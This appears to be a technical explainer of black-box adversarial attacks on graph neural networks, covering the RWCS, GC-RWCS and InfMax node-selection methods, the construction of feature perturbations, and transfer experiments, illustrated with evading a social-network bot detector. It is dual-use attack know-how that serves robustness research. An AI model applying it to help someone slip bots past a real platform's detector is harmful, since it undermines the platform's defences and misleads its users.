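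Suppose the model mislabels 60 bots as genuine instead of 20. The two kinds of error cancel out, and the model labels exactly 400 accounts as bots. Every entry of c is zero, and so is C, whatever ε the attacker adds. Under the proposition, attacking any node would leave the loss unchanged, though an attack on a real graph could still do damage. C is close to zero for any model that predicts each class about as often as it occurs, and departures from the assumptions may then matter more than the column sums.

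In the 2020 experiments, Ma and colleagues constructed ε by averaging the gradient of the loss over all nodes, selecting the features with the largest averages, and raising or lowering each one in the direction that increases the loss. To first order, adding this ε to a randomly chosen node therefore raises the loss on average. An attacker without access to the gradient has to use knowledge of the subject to choose the direction.

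Another limitation of the loss used in the proof is that its first-order estimate counts only nodes the model already misclassifies, while the attack aims to make it misclassify the others. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its gradient is not zero at correctly classified nodes. The same derivation works with cross-entropy if the average of a_j is again the same for every node. The term c_k then becomes the average probability the model gives to class k minus the share of nodes in that class.

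Despite these weaknesses, the experiment on Citeseer supported the prediction about the loss. As Ma and colleagues increased the perturbation strength λ, the cross-entropy loss under RWCS rose almost linearly over a wide range, which they take as evidence that the first-order expansion is a good approximation. But the error rate, which matters more to an attacker, soon stopped rising.

### Other ways to weight neighbours

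The proposition assumes the averaging weights 1/d_i, but the original GCN of Kipf and Welling uses 1/√(d_i d_j). *Graph Unitary Message Passing* (2024) shows that with these weights, the expected Jacobian still separates into one part that depends on the learned weights and another that depends on the graph. The graph part is the L-th power of the matrix of weights 1/√(d_i d_j) instead of M^L. Its entry for nodes j and i equals [M^L]_ji multiplied by √(d_j/d_i).

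Xu and colleagues call the difference small, especially when the two nodes have similar degrees. It can be large when a node with few neighbours affects a node with many, as often happens under a degree cap. Suppose a bot account of degree 2 is friends with a celebrity of degree 50. In a one-layer network that takes a plain average, the bot's features have a weight of 1/50, or 0.02, in the celebrity's output. With the original weights, they have a weight of 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1, five times as much. RWCS therefore underestimates how strongly accounts with few friends affect well-connected ones in the original GCN.

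On the nine-node graph, the nodes stay in the same order. With the original weights and L = 1, the scores are 1.23 for a and b, 1.15 for c, 0.91 for leaves 5 and 6, and 0.85 for leaves 1 to 4. The gaps are smaller, so on a larger graph some nodes with similar scores could change order.

A GAT computes its weights from the nodes' features. Xu and colleagues show that the influence in such models resembles a biased random walk, in which the walker is more likely to move to some neighbours than to others. A no-query attacker doesn't know these probabilities and can only assume that all neighbours are equally likely.

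### The length of the walk

In theory L is the number of layers in the attacked model, but Ma and colleagues set L = 4 against both their two-layer GCN and their seven-layer JK-Nets. For the GCN, a four-step walk counts a node's influence on others three or four steps away, although two layers can pass information only two steps.

JK-Nets also use the outputs of their early layers, so seven steps is not clearly the right walk length for them either. For max-pooling, Xu and colleagues prove that the influence follows a mixture of walks of every length from zero to the number of layers, in proportions that vary by node. A four-step walk lies in the middle of that range.

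Ma and colleagues also tested GC-RWCS, the greedy version of RWCS, with other values of L. The table shows the accuracy (in %) after the attack under the 10% cap, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Model and dataset | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 6 | L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, 2 layers, Cora | 78.6 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| JK-Net with concatenation, 7 layers, Cora | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.5 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
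| GCN, 2 layers, Pubmed | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| JK-Net with concatenation, 7 layers, Pubmed | 62.3 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.9 |

Ma and colleagues report that the results typically vary by no more than 2% as the walk length L changes. Across all their datasets, models and degree caps, the largest gap between the best and the worst L is 2.9 percentage points, for the JK-Nets on Cora under the 30% cap. Setting L = 7 to match the number of layers in the JK-Nets did not help, as L = 3 or L = 4 did slightly better in every case. An attacker who doesn't know the model's depth therefore loses little by choosing a fairly short walk.

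This evidence concerns GC-RWCS and may not fully apply to RWCS. GC-RWCS keeps only the 30 largest entries in each row of M^L and replaces them with ones, so a change in L matters only if it changes which nodes are among those 30. RWCS uses the exact probabilities, which change with every step. On the nine-node graph, a leads c by 0.20 when L = 1 but by less than 0.01 when L = 2. Ma and colleagues did not test walks of one or two steps, so their results do not show how well a walk matching the GCN's depth would work.

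## Why do the highest-scoring nodes make a poor set, and how is a better set chosen?

RWCS scores each node separately and treats the effects of editing several nodes as additive. This works well enough for the loss but not for the number of errors. In the 2020 attack on a GCN on Citeseer, the number of errors soon stopped rising as the perturbation strength λ increased, while the loss kept growing. Ma and colleagues also saw accuracy level off when they chose nodes by PageRank, and when they changed more features of each node instead of changing the same features by larger amounts.

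GC-RWCS, a corrected method, avoids choosing nodes that affect the same targets. Among the strategies tested at large λ, it reduced accuracy the most but raised the loss the least.

### Two attack sets on the nine-node graph

The nine-node graph used earlier to illustrate RWCS shows how this can happen. Nodes a and b share leaves 1 to 4, while c has leaves 5 and 6 to itself. Suppose a one-layer GNN that takes a plain average classifies all nine nodes correctly, each with a margin of 0.6. The attack weight on node j is the fraction of its average that comes from the edited nodes, which is the sum of M_ji over the edited nodes i. If each unit of attack weight reduces the margin by λ, node j flips from correctly classified to misclassified once its attack weight exceeds a threshold of 0.6/λ.

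If the attacker edits a and b, the attack weight is 2/3 on each of leaves 1 to 4, 1/5 on a and b, and zero elsewhere. If the attacker edits a and c, the weight is 1/3 on leaves 1 to 4, 1/5 on a, 1/3 on c and 1/2 on leaves 5 and 6. The table compares the two sets. The loss is the sum of the logit gaps of the misclassified nodes.

| λ | Threshold | Nodes flipped by {a, b} | Nodes flipped by {a, c} | Loss from {a, b} | Loss from {a, c} |
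|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 2.93 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 6 | 8 | 8.67 | 6.67 |
| 8 | 0.075 | 6 | 8 | 20.93 | 18.13 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the set {a, b} has a higher total RWCS score than {a, c} (3.07 against 2.87) but flips 4 nodes instead of 7. Editing a alone flips leaves 1 to 4, because 1/3 exceeds 0.3. Editing b as well doubles the attack weight on those leaves, which raises the loss but adds no errors because the model already misclassifies them. Editing c instead of b flips three more nodes.

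With a threshold of 0.6, the result is reversed. Neither a nor b can flip a leaf alone, but together they flip four. The set {a, c} flips nothing because its weight is spread too thinly. Spreading out the edited nodes helps only when the perturbation is strong enough for one of them to flip other nodes alone.

The last two rows show the number of flipped nodes levelling off. {a, b} cannot flip more than 6 nodes, however large λ becomes, because no path leads from a or b to c and its leaves, but the loss keeps growing by about 3.07 for every unit of λ.

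Earlier research on how products and ideas spread through social networks had found the same overlap. In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) look for a small group of people to win over first so that as many others as possible follow. They ran simulations on a network of 10,748 physicists, linked by the papers they had written together. In one model, a greedy method that added one person at a time, taking into account those already chosen, did about 18% better than choosing the people with the most links and over 40% better than choosing the most central people. Kempe and colleagues explain that many central people may be clustered together, so targeting all of them is unnecessary. In another model, even a random choice did better than both of these simple rules once the group had more than 12 members. Similarly, in several of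 the 2020 tests by Ma and colleagues, random nodes did more damage than those RWCS chose.

Starting points that are close together can also reinforce each other, as a and b do when the threshold is 0.6. Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, study a model where a person joins in only after a fixed number of neighbours have. For random networks that are not too sparse, and under some further assumptions, they prove that the best plan is to put all the starting points in a single community.

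### When one edited node is enough

In 2020, Ma and colleagues analysed this using what they call vulnerable sets. The vulnerable set of node i contains every attack set that makes the model misclassify i. The basic vulnerable set contains only the minimal attack sets, which stop working if any node is removed. With a threshold of 0.3, the minimal attack sets for leaf 1 are {a}, {b} and {leaf 1}. With a threshold of 0.6, they are {a, b}, {a, leaf 1} and {b, leaf 1}.

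The analysis assumes that adding nodes to an attack set never corrects an error, but in real attacks it can. For example, if ε makes accounts look more like bots, it may correct the prediction for a bot that the model had classified as genuine.

Suppose every minimal attack set consists of one node. Each node then covers the targets it can flip alone, and an attack set flips every target that at least one of its members covers. Choosing the best r nodes becomes a maximum coverage problem, in which a target counts once no matter how many members cover it.

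A function that counts covered targets is submodular, which means that adding an element gains less, or at most the same, the larger the set already is. Kempe and colleagues write the condition as

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T) whenever S is a subset of T.

On the nine-node graph with a threshold of 0.3, adding b to the empty set flips 4 nodes and adding it to {a} flips no more than 4, which fits the diminishing returns that submodularity requires. With a threshold of 0.6, adding b to the empty set flips no nodes, but adding it to {a} flips 4, so the number of errors is not submodular.

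Ma and colleagues use two assumptions to deal with cases in which some targets need several edited nodes:

- **Homophily.** If an attack set S of two or more nodes flips any node, it flips b(S) of them, and b(S) is at least 1. The idea is that nodes close together tend to be vulnerable to the same attack sets, so b(S) should usually be large.
- **Considerable perturbation.** Of the b(S) nodes that S flips, a share p(S) would flip if the attacker edited just one well-chosen member of S. This share must be greater than r/(r + 1), where r is the node budget.

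As written, the homophily assumption excludes no attack set, because any set that flips a node flips at least one. The proof relies entirely on the considerable-perturbation assumption, which is very strict. With Cora's budget of 27 nodes, p(S) must exceed 27/28, or 96.4%, for every attack set that flips any node.

Even the nine-node graph violates this assumption when the threshold is 0.3. Editing leaves 1 and 2 flips four nodes, which are a, b and the two leaves. Each leaf needs only its own edit, but a and b each receive 1/5 from either leaf and flip only if the attacker edits both. The share of flipped nodes that need only one edit is therefore one half, while a budget of r = 2 requires more than two thirds. At λ = 4 the threshold is 0.15, and the assumption holds because every nonzero entry of M is at least 1/5.

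### Nearly submodular functions

Under these assumptions, Ma and colleagues prove that the misclassification rate h is approximately submodular. There is a submodular function h̃ that stays close to it for every attack set S:

(1 − γ) h̃(S) ≤ h(S) ≤ (1 + γ) h̃(S), with γ < 1/r.

The function h̃ counts only the errors that a single member of S can cause on its own. It may undercount errors but never overcounts them, and the considerable-perturbation assumption limits how many it misses.

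A simple greedy algorithm works well when the function being maximized is submodular. The algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the element with the largest gain. If the function is submodular and never decreases as the set grows, the resulting set has a value of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that of the best set of the same size. According to *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless P = NP. The degree cap doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it only removes some nodes from the candidates.

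For functions that are only nearly submodular, the proof in the 2020 paper relies on *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024; first presented in 2016). Horel and Singer prove that if γ = δ/r, the greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e − 16δ of the optimum. This bound is positive only when δ is below about 0.04, whereas the result of Ma and colleagues allows any δ below 1. A longer formula in Horel and Singer's theorem still gives a useful guarantee at δ = 1. For r = 27, it is about 19% of the optimum, compared with 63% for exactly submodular functions.

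Both guarantees require an algorithm that can evaluate the function it maximises. A no-query attacker cannot evaluate the misclassification rate, so the theorem is a reason to try a greedy method, but it does not guarantee the result of one that uses only the graph.

### GC-RWCS step by step

GC-RWCS (greedily corrected RWCS) replaces the unknown misclassification rate with a count that the attacker can compute from M^L. The procedure is as follows:

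1. In each row of M^L, replace the l largest nonzero entries with 1 and all other entries with 0. Call the result Q. A 1 in row j and column i means that node i is among the l nodes with the most influence on node j.
2. List as candidates all nodes whose degree is at most m.
3. Add up each candidate's column in Q and pick the node z with the largest sum. Add z to the attack set.
4. Remove z from the candidates, together with every node within k steps of it.
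5. Find every row of Q that has a 1 in column z, and set the whole row to zero.
6. Return to step 3 until the attack set has r nodes.

Step 5 treats every target that z covers as already misclassified, so those targets don't count towards the scores of later picks. This corresponds to the considerable-perturbation assumption. Step 4 reflects homophily, since nodes near z probably affect many of the same targets. Ma and colleagues used L = 4, l = 30 and k = 1 in their main experiments, so step 4 removed only z and its direct neighbours.

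On the nine-node graph, let L = 1, k = 1, r = 2 and m = 5. No row has more than five nonzero entries, so with l = 5 every nonzero entry becomes 1. The table lists the column sums in each round.

| Node | First round | Second round, after picking a |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | already in the set |
| b | 5 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 3 |
| Leaves 1 to 4 | 3 | excluded as neighbours of a |
| Leaves 5 and 6 | 2 | 2 |

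Nodes a and b tie in the first round, and the attacker picks a. This clears the rows of a and of leaf nodes 1 to 4. Node b is two steps from a and remains a candidate, but its sum drops from 5 to 1 because only its own row is left. The attacker picks c next and ends up with {a, c}.

The correction also helps under a stricter degree cap. With m = 3, RWCS picks c and one of c's leaves, which together flip 3 nodes at a threshold of 0.3. GC-RWCS picks c and one of leaves 1 to 4, which together flip 4 nodes.

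Replacing the entries with ones discards the difference between strong and weak influence. Each row of M^L sums to one, so its 30th-largest entry is at most 1/30. GC-RWCS may therefore treat a target as misclassified when the edited node contributes about 3% or less of the target's random-walk weight. This assumption is reasonable for a strong perturbation but too optimistic for a weak one.

### A threshold for every node

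The 2021 paper by Ma and colleagues starts from the number of misclassified nodes instead of correcting a score that they had derived from the loss. It keeps the assumption that each ReLU passes its signal at random, which makes the average logits a linear function of the features. If H̄_j(S) is the vector of node j's average logits when the attacker edits S, then

H̄_j(S) = H̄_j(∅) + V ε · Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji, where V = ρ · W_L ⋯ W_1.

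The sum is the attack weight on node j, now for a network with L layers. The vector Vε has one entry per class, which is the change in that class's logit per unit of attack weight. Vε is the same for every node, so the attack's effect on the logits differs between nodes only because their attack weights differ.

Suppose the model classifies node j correctly. A rival class k overtakes the true class y_j when the gain in its favour exceeds its original deficit:

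([Vε]_k − [Vε]_{y_j}) · Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji > H̄_j(∅)[y_j] − H̄_j(∅)[k].

If ε favours class k over the true class, the attacker can divide both sides by the difference on the left. Node j then flips when

Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji > θ_j, where θ_j = (H̄_j(∅)[y_j] − H̄_j(∅)[k]) / ([Vε]_k − [Vε]_{y_j}).

The numerator is the margin over class k, and the denominator is the effect of ε. For example, a genuine account might have logits of 2.1 for "genuine" and 1.6 for "bot", and one unit of attack weight might lower the first by 0.8 and raise the second by 1.2. The margin is then 0.5 and the effect is 2, so θ_j is 0.25. The account's label flips to "bot" when the edited accounts supply more than a quarter of its random-walk weight. Doubling λ doubles the effect of ε, which halves θ_j.

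With more than two classes, there is one such ratio for each wrong class whose score ε raises relative to the true class, and the smallest ratio is the threshold at which the node flips. If there is no such class, the threshold is infinite. A node that the model misclassifies before the attack normally has a negative threshold, so it counts as an error from the start. The formula fails if ε pushes such a node back towards its true class, because the denominator is then negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. In that case, the attack may correct the error.

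### The linear threshold model

The condition for flipping a node closely resembles the linear threshold model that Kempe and colleagues use for the spread of a product. Each person v gives every neighbour w a weight b_vw, and these weights add up to at most 1. Each person also has a threshold between 0 and 1, and adopts the product once the total weight of the neighbours who have adopted it reaches that threshold. Each adoption may lead to others, and the process continues until no one else adopts. Influence maximization is the problem of choosing a fixed number of initial adopters, or seeds, to maximize the expected final number of adopters.

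To match this model to the attack, Ma and colleagues draw every node twice, once as a possible seed and once as a target. An edge with weight [M^L]_ji runs from seed i to target j, and no edges lead back. An account that flips therefore does not flip its friends in turn, because its prediction changes but its features do not, and only edited features spread the attack. M^L already includes the many steps of message passing. Editing a node does not guarantee that it flips. On the nine-node graph, for example, editing node a does not flip it when the threshold is 0.3.

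Choosing the best seeds would be difficult even if the attacker knew every θ_j. Ma and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard on two-sided graphs of this kind, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses the Set Cover problem, which asks whether r of a given list of subsets together contain every element of a larger set. They create one candidate seed for each subset and one target for each element, and draw an edge of weight α wherever a subset contains an element. Every target has the threshold α/2, so any one seed connected to it can flip it. Therefore r seeds can flip all the targets exactly when r subsets together contain every element. However, the proof allows any pattern of edges, while the weights in an attack come from the powers of a transition matrix, so it doesn't rule out a faster method for that narrower class.

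Fixed thresholds also cause a problem for a greedy method. Kempe and colleagues point out that when thresholds are fixed, the number of adopters is not in general submodular. In their setting, where adoption can spread from person to person, giving everyone the same threshold, such as 1/2, makes it impossible to approximate the optimum to any useful degree, unless P = NP.

### Averaging over unknown thresholds

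A no-query attacker doesn't know the thresholds anyway, since they depend on the model's parameters. Ma and colleagues therefore treat each θ_j as a random number and maximise the expected number of errors. Let F_j(x) be the probability that θ_j is below x, known as the cumulative distribution function. The expected number of errors is then

h(S) = Σ_j F_j( Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji ).

They prove that h is submodular if every F_j is concave for x ≥ 0. A concave curve never gets steeper as x grows, so each further unit of attack weight adds no more to the probability that the node flips than the unit before it. Suppose that editing node i adds 0.2 to the attack weight on target j. If other edits have already raised that weight to 0.5, going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds no more probability than going from 0 to 0.2 would have. The same is true for every target, so it is also true for the sum over all targets.

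A larger positive threshold must never be more likely than a smaller one. The thresholds of different nodes need not be independent, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent.

This shows what goes wrong when every node has a threshold of exactly 0.6. F_j is then 0 up to 0.6 and jumps to 1, so it isn't concave. Spreading the edits out makes sense in the 2021 paper because the attacker assumes that at least some thresholds are low.

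### InfMax-Unif and InfMax-Norm

The attacker still has to choose a distribution. Ma and colleagues try two simple ones and maximise each resulting function greedily.

InfMax-Unif assumes that the thresholds are uniform between −β and τ, for two positive numbers that the paper calls b and a. This gives

h(S) = 1/(τ + β) · Σ_j [ min( Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji , τ ) + β ].

The number β only adds a constant and rescales the total, so it does not affect which nodes the attacker picks. The attacker picks the nodes that maximize the sum of the attack weights, counting at most τ for each target.

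On the nine-node graph with L = 1 and a cap of 0.3, node a gains 0.3 from each of leaves 1 to 4 and 0.2 from itself, or 1.4 in total. Node b would gain the same if it were picked first. Once a is chosen, leaves 1 to 4 have reached the cap, and b gains only the 0.2 from itself. Node c gains 0.3 from itself and 0.3 from each of its two leaves, or 0.9 in total, so the attacker picks c next.

The choice of the second node depends on the cap:

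| Cap τ | Gain of b after a | Gain of c after a | Second pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | c |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | c |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.33 | c |
| 1 or more | 1.53 | 1.33 | b |

With the smallest cap, every target the attacker reaches counts equally, and the gains are in the ratio 1 to 3, as in the second round of GC-RWCS. The two methods are closely related, since replacing M^L in the formula with the matrix of zeros and ones from GC-RWCS and setting τ to 1 gives the same greedy choices as GC-RWCS without the step that excludes neighbours.

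At the other extreme, when τ ≥ 1, the cap has no effect. Each row of M^L sums to one, so no attack weight can exceed 1, and the formula adds up the column sums of the chosen nodes. InfMax-Unif is therefore the same as RWCS in this case. A greedy choice is exactly optimal for this additive function, but only because the function does not account for overlap.

With a cap of 0.6, the attacker assumes that positive thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, so even a small attack weight has some chance of flipping a target. The attacker therefore still prefers c at that cap, although {a, c} would flip no nodes if every threshold were exactly 0.6.

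InfMax-Norm assumes that the thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ (here not the activation function):

h(S) = 1/2 · Σ_j [ 1 + erf( Σ_{i in S} [M^L]_ji / (σ√2) ) ].

The error function erf rises steeply at first and then flattens, so adding weight to a target always brings some gain, but the gain shrinks as the weight grows. With σ = 0.3 on the nine-node graph, the gains after picking a are 0.73 for b and 1.27 for c. The gain for b is larger than under a cap of 0.3 because a second edit still makes leaves 1 to 4 somewhat more likely to flip.

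Ma and colleagues set both τ and σ to 0.01 for all datasets and models. Varying them from 0.005 to 0.02 changed the results relatively little, especially for InfMax-Norm. These values suit a strong perturbation. When the perturbation is weak, the thresholds are larger, so the best cap should be larger too. Accordingly, RWCS sometimes did better than InfMax-Unif with τ = 0.01 when λ was very small, for instance against GCNs. An attacker who can make only slight changes should therefore have less reason to spread them out.

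Ma and colleagues also plotted the chosen nodes on a small artificial graph with four communities. InfMax-Unif, InfMax-Norm and GC-RWCS spread their picks more evenly over the communities than the weaker strategies did. Only GC-RWCS has a rule that excludes neighbours of chosen nodes, so the other two spread their picks solely because a node adds less to the total when its weight overlaps with that of nodes already chosen.

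### What the greedy guarantee covers

Both versions of h are submodular and never decrease as the attack set grows, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the expected number of errors, calculated with the assumed thresholds. This expectation depends only on the graph and one chosen number, so an attacker who makes no queries can calculate it, unlike the true misclassification rate.

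The guarantee does not cover the errors a particular trained model makes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the real thresholds probably differ greatly from the assumed distributions. For example, InfMax-Norm gives every node a 50% chance of a negative threshold, which implies that the model misclassifies half the nodes before any attack. Their GCNs actually misclassified between 14% and 25%. This mismatch alone does not harm the choice of nodes, which depends only on the shape of the distribution above zero, but a wrong shape there can lead to a worse set.

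Even with the right distributions, one model could differ from the average. If the thresholds were independent, the differences would largely cancel out in a big graph. On Cora's 2,708 nodes, the standard deviation of the error rate would be at most about one percentage point. But neighbours in a GNN share much of their input, so their thresholds are probably related, and an attack could do much more or much less damage than expected. Ma and colleagues leave the size of this effect to future work.

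### Thresholds in 1,000 trained models

The condition for submodularity is easier to check than the exact distributions. Ma and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora 1,000 times from different random starting weights and calculated θ_j for each trained model. They plotted a histogram of the 1,000 values for each of 18 randomly selected nodes. In most cases the histogram falls as θ_j rises above zero, as the proof requires. Many of the histograms resemble a normal distribution.

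The calculation is approximate because nobody knows ρ, the probability that a path is active, and Ma and colleagues set it to 1. A different constant would stretch or shrink the histogram without changing whether it rises or falls. More seriously, they judged the shapes by eye, for a few nodes, one type of model and one dataset. A bell-shaped histogram meets the condition exactly only if its peak is at or below zero. For a node that most of the trained models classify correctly by a similar margin, the peak could well lie above zero, and the expected number of errors might then not be submodular. Ma and colleagues claim only that the condition holds approximately.

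## What is added to the features, and can it be chosen without the model?

The selection rules take the vector ε as given, but the damage depends as much on ε as on the nodes, because θ_j falls only if ε pushes the logits of node j towards a wrong class. To construct ε, an attacker has to decide which features to change, in which direction and by how much. In their 2020 experiments, Ma and colleagues used the model under attack to choose the features and the directions. Reviewers objected, and later work found other ways to construct ε.

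### The 2020 formula

For each feature d, Ma and colleagues add up the gradient of the loss over all nodes:

g_d = Σ_i ∂L(H, y)/∂X_id

They keep the J features with the largest |g_d|, where J is 2% of the number of features, rounded down, and set

ε_d = λ · sign(g_d) for those J features, and ε_d = 0 for the rest.

Suppose a bot detector uses four features and J is 2. The sums are −3.1 for account age, 0.4 for posts per day, 2.2 for the share of posts with a link and −0.8 for having a photo. Then ε lowers the age by λ, raises the share of links by λ and leaves the other two unchanged. The same λ applies to every feature, so the features need a common scale. A change of 1 is trivial for an age in days but is the whole range of a share, which runs from 0 to 1. Bag-of-words features avoid this problem because every entry has the same kind of value.

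In the simplified GCN behind Proposition 1, the graph drops out of g_d. Each row of M^L sums to one, so adding up the gradients over all nodes i gives

g = Vᵀ Σ_j a_j, where V = ρ · W_L ⋯ W_1.

With the Carlini–Wagner loss, the sum of the vectors a_j again reflects which classes the model predicts too often. With two classes, a few errors can reverse the direction of the change, but the choice of features is stable. On the platform where the model labels 440 accounts as bots but only 400 are, the formula picks the features that best separate bots from genuine accounts and moves each towards "bot". If the model labelled 399 accounts as bots instead, the formula would pick the same features and reverse every sign.

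### The size of λ

Ma and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main experiments and describe ε as small. Whether it is small depends on how they scaled the features, which the 2020 paper does not specify. If an entry is 1 for a word that occurs in the paper and 0 for a word that doesn't, a change of 1 is the difference between absence and presence. On Cora, the attacker makes 28 such changes to each edited paper, so a paper that contains 20 of the 1,433 words would have more entries changed than it has nonzero entries.

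Many GNN implementations first divide each row of X by its sum. Each word in the 20-word paper then has the value 0.05, so a change of 1 is as large as all 20 words combined. The 28 changes together are 28 times as large as the whole row.

The fixed vector also produces impossible values. Adding 1 for a word already present gives 2, and subtracting 1 for an absent word gives −1. Since most papers lack most words, almost every edited paper ends up with −1 for the features that ε lowers. An attacker who can only submit real text would have to skip those changes, which would weaken the attack.

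### The black-box objection

One reviewer of Ma and colleagues' 2020 paper wrote that the method is "not truly black-box" because computing ε requires gradients. Computing those gradients requires the model's weights and, because the loss covers all nodes, every node's true label, and a no-query attacker has neither.

Ma and colleagues answer that they use the gradients to simulate an attacker's knowledge of the subject. A real attacker would know what the features mean, but the benchmark datasets lack descriptions of them. The researchers also stress that they take little from the gradients, only a short list of features and one direction for each, averaged over the whole graph. The choice of ε does not depend on which nodes the attacker edits.

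The attack uses little information about the model, but it is the most useful information an attacker could get. Choosing 28 of Cora's 1,433 features and a sign for each takes about 220 yes-or-no answers, whereas the two-layer GCN has about 46,000 weights. Someone who understands the subject could probably name some words that mark a paper as belonging to one field, but it is less clear that they would find the 28 that matter most to a particular model. Neither of the two papers by Ma and colleagues tests a vector with randomly chosen features or signs, which would have shown how much of the damage depends on this information.

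### A test with made-up data

Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the attacker's knowledge did not come from the model. They generated two graphs of 3,000 nodes with the Barabási–Albert method, which adds nodes one at a time and links each mostly to nodes that already have many neighbours. Each node has 10 features, which are absolute values of draws from a normal distribution. To label a node, they totalled each feature over the node and its neighbours, multiplied each total by that feature's weight and added up the 10 results. The label is 1 if this sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

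The attacker knows a couple of the features with large weights but nothing about the trained GCN. The table shows the GCN's accuracy (in %) after the attack under three degree caps.

| Choice of nodes | Graph 1, 10% cap | Graph 1, 20% cap | Graph 1, 30% cap | Graph 2, 10% cap | Graph 2, 20% cap | Graph 2, 30% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
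| Random | 79.3 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 79.6 | 82.2 |
| Degree | 77.9 | 77.5 | 79.2 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| PageRank | 76.7 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| Betweenness | 76.3 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| RWCS | 74.9 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
| GC-RWCS | 74.0 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 78.9 | 78.4 |

On the first graph under the 10% cap, GC-RWCS reduced accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for random nodes. GC-RWCS was the best strategy in four of the six columns, and choosing nodes by degree was slightly better in the other two. Some of the variation has little to do with the strategies. On the second graph, for example, random nodes did more damage under the 20% cap than under the looser 10% cap, although a stricter cap should weaken an attack.

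The experiment shows that the attack can work without gradients when the attacker's beliefs about the features are correct, but the conditions favour the attacker. The labels follow a rule that a one-layer GNN without activation functions can reproduce exactly, so someone who knows the large weights knows much of what a good model would learn. Two features out of 10 are also a much larger share than 28 out of 1,433, and far easier to guess.

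### Twenty substitute models

In 2021, Ma and colleagues conceded that their earlier set-up was "not completely black-box" and stopped using the victim's gradients. They now construct one vector per dataset as follows:

1. Train 20 GCNs on the dataset, splitting the nodes into training, validation and test sets differently from the models under attack.
2. For each GCN, average the gradient of the loss over all nodes, which gives every feature a signed score.
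3. Discard any feature whose score does not have the same sign in at least 16 of the 20 GCNs.
4. From the remaining features, pick the 2% with the largest average absolute score.
5. Raise or lower each of these by λ, following the sign that most of the GCNs share.

The third step guards against unstable signs, since a feature whose direction depends on a few errors in one training run is unlikely to pass. Ma and colleagues then use the same vector against every GCN, GAT and JK-Net they attack on that dataset, although for GAT and JK-Net the attacker does not have the right type of model.

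The procedure does not use the victim's weights, but it still needs labels. Each substitute GCN trains on labelled nodes, and the averaged loss again covers all nodes. The substitutes also train on the same graph as the victim. If each training set is a random 60% of the nodes, a substitute's training set contains on average 60% of the victim's training nodes. The attack is grey-box because it uses training labels to build the substitutes. The node selection in the 2021 paper needs only the graph, but the complete attack in its experiments needs considerably more information.

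Ma and colleagues also raised λ from 1 to 10. A value of 10 is impossible for a bag of words whether or not one divides each row by its sum. The larger λ also makes it difficult to tell how well the new vector replaces the old one. The 2021 paper reports results for both, and attacks on random nodes allow the fairest comparison because they leave node selection aside. These are the accuracies (in %) on Cora under the 10% cap:

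| Model | No attack | Victim's gradients, λ = 1 | Substitutes' gradients, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.5 | 81.7 | 77.6 |
| JK-Net with max-pooling | 85.9 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| GAT | 87.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |

The new vector is ten times as large as the old one. It did about twice as much damage to the GCN, which has the same architecture as the substitutes, but about the same amount of damage to the other two models. Either the substitutes' gradients suit those models less well, or λ = 1 was already enough to flip most of the nodes within reach.

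### The same vector on molecules

A study of a different task, graph classification, comes closer to separating these two explanations. In this task, a model assigns one class to a whole graph, such as a molecule. *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) proposes an attack called CAMA that reuses the 2020 formula with cross-entropy as the loss. CAMA edits the nodes that contribute most to the model's decision, according to a technique for explaining predictions. The attacker calculates a separate ε for each graph and adds it to 10% of the graph's nodes, changing 10% of the features by λ = 0.1.

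Wang and colleagues calculate ε first from the gradients of the model under attack and then from those of a surrogate GCN, with the same λ. They also apply the vector to random nodes, and the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three other types of GNN then lose on two collections of chemical compounds.

| Model | NCI1, own gradients | NCI1, GCN's gradients | COX2, own gradients | COX2, GCN's gradients |
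|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 19.03 | 6.59 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| IGNN | 33.92 | 9.32 | 7.05 | 7.26 |
| g-U-Nets | 55.57 | 13.14 | 11.54 | 9.19 |

On NCI1, the attack lost between about two thirds and three quarters of its effect when it used gradients from another model instead of the victim's. On COX2 it lost little, and against IGNN it lost nothing. How well a vector transfers between models therefore varies greatly from dataset to dataset, and an attacker without access to the victim could not tell in advance how well one would transfer.

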